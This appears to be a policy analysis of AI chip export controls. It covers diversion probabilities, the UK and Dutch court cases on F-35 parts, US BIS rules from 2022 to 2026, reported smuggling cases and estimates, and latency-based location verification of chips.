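Suppose exporters make 100 shipments of 1,000 chips each, and each shipment independently has a 5% chance of diversion. Any one shipment will probably stay where it should, but the chance of at least one diversion is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. On average, five shipments, or 5,000 chips, will be diverted.

Under the EAR knowledge test, none of the exporters knows of a diversion. If nothing else requires a licence, they can lawfully send all 100 shipments even if they expect about five to be diverted. Treating the 100 shipments as one transaction would reverse the result, because a diversion somewhere in the batch is almost certain. BIS's 2004 draft tied knowledge to a fact or circumstance relating to the particular transaction, which suggests the agency would judge each shipment separately.

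A licensing office is in a different position from an exporter because it sees every company's applications. If ten companies send ten shipments each, and each shipment has a 5% chance of being diverted, each company faces a 40% chance that at least one of its own is diverted. Across all 100 shipments the chance is 99.4%, which only the government can see. This is a good reason to let officials act on a lower probability than the one that makes an exporter liable. Under Article 11, for example, a 5% risk would justify considering delivery checks on every shipment. Whether 5% is a "clear risk" depends on how "clear" is read, and the answer under Article 7 depends on what each successful sale is worth.

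Red flags help to separate the shipments. Suppose a particular warning sign appears in 80% of the sales that end in diversion and in 10% of honest ones. Among the 100 shipments, about four bad ones and nine or ten honest ones will show it. A shipment with the sign has a risk of about 30%:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

This is six times the original risk but still well short of "more likely than not". If a second, independent sign is equally informative, a shipment that shows both has a risk of about 77%. One red flag is therefore often enough reason to ask questions, but not to conclude that the buyer is lying.

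It matters a great deal whether the shipments' risks of diversion are independent. If all 100 shipments pass through one broker who has a 5% chance of being a smuggler, most likely none will be diverted, but there is a 5% chance of losing them all. The expected loss is still 5,000 chips. But one discovered diversion would be strong evidence against the other 99 shipments, whereas with independent buyers it would be no evidence about them. An exporter that kept using the broker after such a discovery would have difficulty denying knowledge.

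### Past conduct as evidence: arms for Saudi Arabia

Courts have mostly left the prediction to ministers but have sometimes required them to examine the evidence for it. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), a campaign group challenged British arms licences for Saudi Arabia, whose air force was bombing Yemen. The UK had to refuse licences if there was a clear risk of the arms being used in serious violations of the laws of war. Officials had collected reports of Saudi strikes and relied on their close contact with the Saudi armed forces, but had not tried to determine whether particular past strikes were violations.

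The English Court of Appeal held that this was irrational, and therefore unlawful. It reasoned that officials could reach a conclusion about many strikes, even if not about all, and that a pattern of past violations was plainly relevant to the risk of future ones. The court required the government to retake the decisions, but did not suspend the licences or find that a clear risk existed. In July 2020 ministers concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents, found no clear risk and resumed licensing.

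By the same reasoning, a licensing office that knew chips had gone missing from a distributor's earlier customers would have to consider what had happened to those chips before judging the distributor's next sale. But the method is likely to work less well for diversion than for air strikes, since air strikes leave witnesses and craters, while a distributor's record may look clean only because nobody has checked it.

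### The F-35 spares pool in the English courts

The F-35 cases concern parts for which the exporter often cannot identify the final user. Eight partner countries, led by the United States, build and maintain the F-35 combat aircraft. Britain supplies parts to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a Global Spares Pool that all users can draw on. Israel is not a partner, but it buys the aircraft and can use the pool.

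On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The Foreign Secretary had decided that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, and that "the only conclusion available to him" was that there was a clear risk of serious violations. But the government exempted F-35 parts unless it could identify them as going to Israel. Officials had advised that it could stop direct exports, but that it was generally impossible to determine the end user of parts in the shared pool.

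As in the 100-shipment example, nobody could say where a particular part would end up, but the High Court accepted that some British-made parts would ultimately reach Israel. If the test had applied to each part separately, the government could plausibly have denied knowing the destination of any of them. Ministers accepted that they were departing from the criteria rather than using that argument to pass the clear-risk test. They departed from the criteria because the Defence Secretary had advised that suspending British supplies would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and endanger international peace and security.

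The judges considered why Britain could not compromise by supplying parts on the condition that they not be passed on to Israel. According to the Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025), the High Court found that Britain could not unilaterally instruct the programme to keep parts from Israel, and that the partners' memorandum of understanding did not allow it. The government could also reasonably conclude that it had no realistic chance of persuading the other partners. As the sole supplier of many critical parts, Britain could stop the programme, but it could not decide who received which parts.

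On 30 June 2025, the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. It held that English judges could not decide whether the exemption broke treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law, and that it was for ministers to weigh the risks in Gaza against the security of Britain and its allies. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November. According to its press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), two of the three remaining grounds of appeal were unarguable because the minister had not purported to apply the criteria when making the exemption.

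The published criteria had always allowed for "specific measures" that ministers announce to Parliament, so "will not grant a licence" meant that ministers would not grant one without announcing an exception. Al-Haq also objected that the government had weighed "unspecified" violations against carefully described harms to the F-35 programme. The court rejected the challenge, but the complaint has some force as a matter of method. Officials who only need to know whether a risk is clear can stop once they decide it is, but ministers who then weigh that risk against something else also need to know how large it is.

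### The same parts in the Netherlands

The Netherlands hosts one of three regional warehouses for US-owned F-35 parts, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license*. A permanent licence from 2016 allowed deliveries to several countries, including Israel. After October 2023 the minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations then sued.

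The district court in The Hague rejected their request in December 2023. TRT World's *Dutch court rejects bid to halt transfer of F-35 jet parts* reports that the government's lawyer had argued a ban would be pointless because "the United States would deliver these parts to Israel from another place". This argument is about whether refusal would change anything, so it can be correct even when misuse is certain. The British judges similarly found that suspending British parts would not remove the risk to life in Gaza.

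On 12 February 2024 the appeals court ordered the exports to stop because it found a clear risk that Israel might use the aircraft in serious violations of international law, according to JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024). The judges allowed for a new licence if Israel became involved in a war with other countries or armed groups in the region. Such a licence would need a condition concerning Israel, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Compliance could be hard to check because an aircraft with a Dutch-supplied part can fly to more than one front.

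The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) partly reversed this on 3 October. It held that the appeals court should not have assessed the risk itself, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence. Unlike the English judges, it treated the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU criteria as binding in domestic law. If the minister found a clear risk, he could no longer allow the exports. The government's reading, reproduced on berthub.eu, is that it may not consider wider foreign policy interests in such a reassessment. On that reading, a Dutch minister who had reviewed the licence under the criteria could not then have made the British exemption.

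This arrangement has a serious weakness, because the Supreme Court also held that a minister may reassess an existing licence when circumstances change but has no duty to do so. A minister can therefore avoid the strict test that a reassessment requires by leaving an old licence alone. This gives governments a reason not to reassess licences, much as the knowledge test would give exporters a reason not to make enquiries if it didn't cover wilful avoidance.

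In November 2025 the government kept Israel excluded from the licence. A ceasefire had begun in October, but ministers thought one month was too short to judge whether it would last, according to their letter in the Tweede Kamer (2025). They promised another review within six months. A member of parliament had also asked whether countries that receive F-35 parts from or through the Netherlands should refrain from passing them on to Israel. Ministers answered "No", in a reply also published on berthub.eu, explaining that the court's order did not cover exports to other countries. PAX's *Crucial victory*, a statement by one of the organisations that supported the lawsuit, accordingly claims only that no Dutch parts have gone "directly" to Israel since February 2024.

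Both governments stopped consignments marked for Israel but let parts enter a supply chain from which Israel could draw. A seller that supplies a shared stock will usually know less about the final user than one that ships to a named customer, so a test based on knowledge of the destination favours sales to shared stocks. Selling AI chips to a distributor's warehouse or a large cloud provider could have the same effect unless the exporter has a duty to find out who draws on it.

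Shared stocks can also reach people whom no partner intended to supply. In late 2026, after a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 parts, the Dutch parliament asked whether a situation like the one in Australia could also arise in the Netherlands. The government addressed the question in its letter of 4 December (1848.nl, *Aanvullende schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht 'Problemen voor de F-35'*, 2026).

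### Why not require certainty, and the cost to honest buyers

Officials can almost never be certain what a buyer will do in the future. Dishonest buyers will hide their plans, and even honest ones may change their minds or go bankrupt and sell their equipment. If officials had to be certain of diversion before refusing a licence, they could refuse very few applications unless the buyer admitted its plans. Conditions on future conduct would also be unusable, because officials could never show in time that a breach was coming.

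In 2024, British officials assessed the evidence about Gaza and concluded that the clear-risk test was met, but that they did not have actual knowledge that British exports would be used in war crimes. If the test had required actual knowledge, they would have had no ground for suspending the 30 licences.

A government that waits for certain evidence will often act only after the goods have left. When the Dutch government revoked two other export licences for Israel, the exporters had already used them. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands no longer had actual control over the goods and that the revocation was meant to send a signal.

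The main objection to low thresholds is that they mostly affect buyers who have done nothing wrong. If officials refused all 100 shipments in the example, they would prevent five diversions and block 95 lawful sales. Refusing only those with the first warning sign would prevent four diversions and block nine or ten lawful sales, which still affects more honest buyers than dishonest ones. The burden also falls more heavily on buyers in some countries. A Malaysian university now faces a licence requirement because the US government considers diversion more likely in Malaysia, and the university can do little about that.

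If a diverted shipment does *H* units of harm and an honest one does *B* units of good, refusal is better on average once the probability of diversion exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*). When the harm is 19 times the benefit, that threshold is 5%, so refusal can be justified even if most of the shipments refused would have been honest. When the harm only equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. Much of the disagreement about thresholds for AI chips is probably about *H*, which more evidence about buyers won't settle.

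This calculation assumes that officials must either approve or refuse. They can also ask for more information, limit the quantity or require an inspection, all of which burden an honest buyer less than losing the chips. A low threshold is much easier to defend when it leads to one of these measures and the buyer has a practical way to clear itself. A 2004 BIS proposal, later abandoned, offered exporters a similar way to clear themselves. A company that reported its red flags before shipment and explained how it had resolved them could expect an answer within 45 days in most cases, and protection from enforcement over those red flags. It would have lost that protection by withholding what it knew.

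## Chip controls from 2022 and the evidence of diversion

When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could still buy them without a licence. Over the next four years BIS widened the licence requirement several times, largely because chips were reaching China through other countries. The evidence of this diversion is substantial, but most of it consists of accusations and estimates.

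### Performance, destination and headquarters

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send chips above a specified performance threshold, or computers containing them, to China. It also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said it was extremely difficult to make chips above the threshold without American technology or tools.

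A laboratory can check whether a chip exceeds a performance threshold, but companies can design chips to fall just below it. Chip companies such as Nvidia did this with the 2022 limits, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. BIS learned that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, and in October 2023 it tightened the limits to include them.

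The 2023 rule also widened the licence requirement to cover most countries in three groups that raise security concerns, including some in the Middle East (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS applied a presumption of denial only to sales to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. It would normally approve sales to the other countries unless the buyer was a company from Macau or an embargoed country. Those companies needed a licence wherever they were, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by having a subsidiary take delivery in Malaysia.

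In the invented sale, the designer could still have supplied the Malaysian data centre without a licence, because the data centre was not Chinese-owned, Malaysia was not on the list, and renting out computing was not an export. The designer had to find out who owned the data centre and watch for signs that the chips would be sent on elsewhere. BIS added five red flags to help, and an exporter that could not resolve one was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. The controls therefore relied heavily on the seller, which could lose business by asking awkward questions.

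Some companies also found the rules hard to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified some of the calculations.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its exceptions

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and added a control on model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one of its aims was to give companies and countries access to large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures.

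The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy chips almost freely. Macau and the countries under US arms embargo remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

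A data-centre company could buy more if BIS approved it as a "validated end user", which required it to meet security standards and report regularly to BIS. An approved company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could build in most of the world under a single authorisation. It could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

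A cap limits the harm from undetected diversion. If every chip licensed under a country's cap secretly went to China, the loss would be about 50,000 H100s. The exception for small orders weakened this limit, because 30 shell companies could have bought, without applying for a licence, as many chips in total as the cap allowed. Approved companies had a continuing reason to comply, since BIS could withdraw an approval they needed for their next data centre.

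The rule was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, that it would not enforce it. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). During those 18 months most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia still needed no licence, and HeadTopics reports that data-centre capacity multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

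### The guidance of May 2025

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it published guidance in which it asked exporters to do more checking themselves. It listed new red flags and recommended enquiries about new customers and about companies that rent out computing power, especially those outside a group of countries made up largely of US allies. It also encouraged exporters to ask buyers for information and written assurances, and a buyer's refusal could be a red flag.

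A separate policy statement covered training AI models for companies from restricted countries. An exporter might need a licence if it knew that its chips would be used for this training and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its Entity List for supporting such training, even if they had broken no rule. Foreign parties on that list need a licence to receive US items.

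Guidance covers every sale and requires few officials. But the exporter keeps the buyer's answers in its own files, and BIS may not see them until it investigates, probably after the chips have shipped. A licence application would give BIS much of the same information before shipment.

### TSMC and the chips made for Huawei

A company can also obtain restricted chips by misdescribing them to the manufacturer. Most chip designers pay a foundry to make their chips, and the foundry relies partly on the customer's description. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, made what turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor for the Chinese designer Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC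 through front companies.

BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. In some cases, the foundry's contract could prevent it from examining the customer's design files.

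In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the presumption. A foundry must assume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip, which needs a licence for export anywhere. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if an approved packaging company vouches for the chip's technical details. Designers from Taiwan and certain other partner countries can also qualify temporarily if they give the foundry information to pass to BIS.

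The manufacturing process and transistor count are a better basis for a condition than the customer's word, because the foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Neither company has to predict who will eventually use the chip.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule created doubt about whether foundries still had to comply. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, asked the government to confirm that they did, though he acknowledged that they had generally complied. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had extended the designers' deadline to apply for approval to 31 December, so the bureau evidently still considered the duties relevant.

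The November 2026 rule tightened the presumption further. Israeli designers, for example, now need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight. TSMC has reportedly held up some shipments while it reviews its customers, though it has not confirmed this (The Vanguard USA, *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026). An unnamed source said the rule also affected chips for phones and cars. A presumption that doesn't depend on suspicion will delay many harmless orders.

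BIS has also tried to discourage the use of the Huawei chips. In guidance issued in May 2025, it warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in violation of US controls. Companies that use them may therefore breach the US prohibition on dealing in items involved in a violation.

### Admissions, charges and suspicions

Two publications collect many of the reported cases involving Nvidia chips: *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The evidence ranges from a plea agreement to an unexplained gap in an inventory.

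| Case | Scale | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | About 1,800 H100s | Plea agreement; chips believed to have reached China |
| Singapore server case | Servers worth about $390 million | Three people charged with fraud in 2025 |
| People linked to Super Micro | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | Three people charged in the US in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 processors unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List since November 2026; denies wrongdoing |

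The Super Micro charges involve the most money. Prosecutors accuse three people linked to the Californian server maker, including a co-founder, of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China through brokers. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but Epoch AI notes that it explicitly places only $510 million worth there, shipped in April and May 2025.

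The accused allegedly used decoy servers to deceive auditors, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from the Office of Senator Cotton (2026). If so, checking a random sample of serial numbers might have found nothing wrong. But prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, so comparing its orders with its floor space and power supply should have raised suspicion.

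### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's records of the company's sites accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 might be in China, but they might also be in storage or at a site missing from the records. Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

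The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore cooperated with an on-site post-shipment check at the company the same month. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, when it also listed six other companies.

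By then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that Megaspeed was not on the list, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

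BIS can list a company without proving a crime, and it cited a significant risk that these seven would divert advanced computing products. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argued that the listing would do essentially nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips, because BIS had omitted a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad. Megaspeed's applications also now face a presumption of denial, a stricter policy than the one for other Singapore companies. McGuire's objection therefore seems to matter mainly for less powerful chips. Either way, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the listing.

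### Steps by Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it can act when someone breaks its own laws. In February 2025 its police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered in November 2026 to help the US carry out more checks, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

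Wong said the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy these chips. However, most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, so inspectors there can see few of them. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. This difference doesn't prove diversion, because a company can order chips in one country and take delivery in another.

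Malaysia has promised to tell data-centre operators not to host blacklisted companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Its second finance minister says Malaysia had not approved the suspect shipments. Malaysia has a strong financial reason to cooperate, because data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. If operators also disclose their chip imports and power use, as the trade minister has said they must, officials could look for data centres that have bought far more chips than they appear to be running.

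### Nvidia's denials

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. Critics reply that intermediary companies can route servers through third countries, HeadTopics reports. The weight makes casual theft unlikely, but freight companies can easily carry such loads.

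Nvidia's defenders say it may not have had verified evidence of diversion and cannot track every product after selling it. The second point is reasonable for chips that have passed through several resellers, but less convincing for a large direct customer whose sites Nvidia had catalogued. Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export-control compliance.

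### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Its estimate for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

For the 2024 estimate, the researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buy larger quantities and send some of the chips on. They used press reports to choose plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, and ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The researchers also found 132 online listings for controlled chips in China, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although they considered this figure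 unreliable.

Epoch AI later estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025 (90% range), with a median of 660,000. This unit counts a more powerful chip as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of diversion in two ways. It first added up known allegations, then adjusted the total down for claims that might be false and up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by their likely sales and allowed for chips that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

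The similarity of the two results is somewhat less reassuring because some of the same chips may appear in both calculations, and the second uses some of CNAS's assumptions. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, which gives a narrower range than either had alone. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent.

Trade statistics offer a more independent comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China and importers therefore have less to hide than exporters. But the two customs authorities might also classify goods differently or disagree about where they came from. The figures do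 not show how many of the servers contained restricted chips.

### The bias in counting detected cases

The known cases in Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for about 252,000 of these, or 89%. If both proved false, only about 30,000 would remain. The list could therefore overstate diversion in the cases it includes, even though it leaves out cases that nobody has found.

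To correct for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power has been detected, with a median of about 25%. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total depends heavily on this assumption. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged smuggling took place, the total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

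The detection rate also depends on whether one counts schemes or chips. Suppose there are ten large schemes of 10,000 chips each and 90 small ones of 100 chips each, for a total of 109,000 chips. If investigators discover half of the large schemes and 5% of the small ones, on average they will know of fewer than 10% of the schemes but about 46% of the chips. Counting only the known cases gives about 50,000 chips, less than half the true figure. Dividing that count by the share of schemes detected gives more than 500,000, almost five times the true figure.

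Known cases are also a poor guide to trends. Investigations can take years, so there will seem to have been less smuggling in the most recent period than there was. For example, BIS had stopped Super Micro shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment made the case public. A rise in reported cases could mean that smuggling has increased, or that more journalists and investigators are looking for it.

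Officials don't claim to know the total either. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in January 2025 that its controls had been effective but "not entirely prevented" diversion. In remarks quoted in the letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, Kessler said that his agency catches significant smuggling but that he fears this is "just the tip of the iceberg".

### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. CNAS estimates from Commerce Department budget documents that about $55 million a year is spent on export enforcement, which covers many products besides AI chips. It also estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

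Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that one US export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and that officials have historically inspected less than 1% of goods. These figures are unofficial and come from a less neutral source, since Kit Conklin, who wrote the article, is an executive at the compliance company Exiger and supports a bill to require location checks on chips.

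If inspectors visited a random 1% of data centres each year, a data centre that diverted chips for three years would have about a 97% chance of never being visited in that time. BIS can improve on this by choosing suspicious sites, as the visit to Megaspeed suggests, but it needs tips, trade data or reports from exporters to identify them. A buyer whose paperwork looks normal may not appear suspicious in any of these.

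## Checking where a chip is: location verification, 2025 to 2026

BIS can send inspectors to very few data centres, but it could check many more chips if each one could prove over a network roughly where it was. The leading proposal is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server in a known place. A quick answer is good evidence that the chip is not in China, but a slow one shows very little. The American chip industry resisted a bill to require location checks in 2025, but by the end of 2026 Nvidia was requiring some of its customers to use location software.

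### How a quick reply limits distance

Satellite positioning might seem the obvious method. However, GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and smugglers could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Timing a reply avoids the first problem and makes faking harder:

1. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
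2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The calculation relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back:

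distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Suppose a chip in the Malaysian data centre from the hypothetical sale replies to a server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,800 km in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 900 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply because the round trip is 5,200 km.

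The chip will usually be much closer than the limit, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 of the 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. The server could subtract those 2 milliseconds, but then a chip that signed faster than expected could be beyond the calculated limit.

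A reply time shows only the maximum distance to a chip. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the server, whether in Shenzhen or in the building next door on a congested network. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat a very wide range of possible locations as a red flag. That is reasonable for a chip that used to reply in 6 milliseconds, but less so for one whose connection has always been slow.

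*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine distance estimates from several servers to narrow down the location. For example, if the same chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 1 millisecond, it is within 150 km of that city and can't be in Singapore, about 300 km away.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, puts the precision of this method at about 50 miles (80 km). Light takes about half a millisecond to travel that distance and back, so this precision requires a nearby server and very little delay in the network or the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision as relatively low. But a 900 km limit is enough to rule out China, though it doesn't distinguish Malaysia from Singapore.

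### What has to be true for the check to work

The secret key has to stay inside the chip, because anyone with a copy could answer in the chip's place. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is directly on the chip. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, which a determined government might have.

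The landmark server must also be where its operator says it is and under that operator's sole control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an adversary could take over a server and falsify its timings, or manipulate network delays in either direction. Artificially long delays make a chip's location uncertain. Unusually fast connections mainly affect systems that estimate distance from typical internet speeds, since no connection can beat the speed of light.

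A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so the method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Officials would have to notice when expected responses didn't arrive, for example from chips that were due to start operating in Malaysia in March.

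Some chips will stop responding to location checks for innocent reasons, such as breaking down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. One unresponsive chip would mean little, but breakdowns could hardly explain 500 in a month. To tell routine breakdowns from suspicious losses, BIS would need a register of which chips should be at each site, kept up to date as operators replaced them.

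### Prototypes and costs

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Transformer reports that the prototype used rented Google servers, so a chip company might not need to build its own network of landmarks. The demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can take part in such a check, but weaker evidence of how well the check would work at thousands of sites, where some owners would try to cheat.

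The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 per server each year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and adding another chip to the system would cost almost nothing. Even $12.5 million is less than a quarter of what BIS is thought to spend on all export enforcement.

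Estimates of the time required vary more. IAPS estimates as little as six months, according to Transformer, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because the checks serve different purposes. A check that helps BIS choose which sites to visit can tolerate more errors than one that rival governments rely on for a treaty.

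### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Operators install the software themselves, and it sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software can't switch off a chip or change how the chip works. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia could use delays in communication with its servers to estimate which country a chip was in, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

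Nvidia's monitoring software was optional for operators, so Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, and later began using its control over supply to make some customers adopt it.

By 6 November 2026, Nvidia required new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol. Partners have a reason to agree because they get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

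On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. They will have to use the software to show the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also not given a starting date or explained how it will verify location during an audit.

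Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported, and the figure doesn't show whether the software has detected any diversion. TecnoAndroid adds that the software can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It collects data from older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, without that confirmation. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could add a similar check.

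The new requirement makes it harder for a rental company that wants more chips from Nvidia to refuse monitoring. It is probably less effective against a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never intends to run them.

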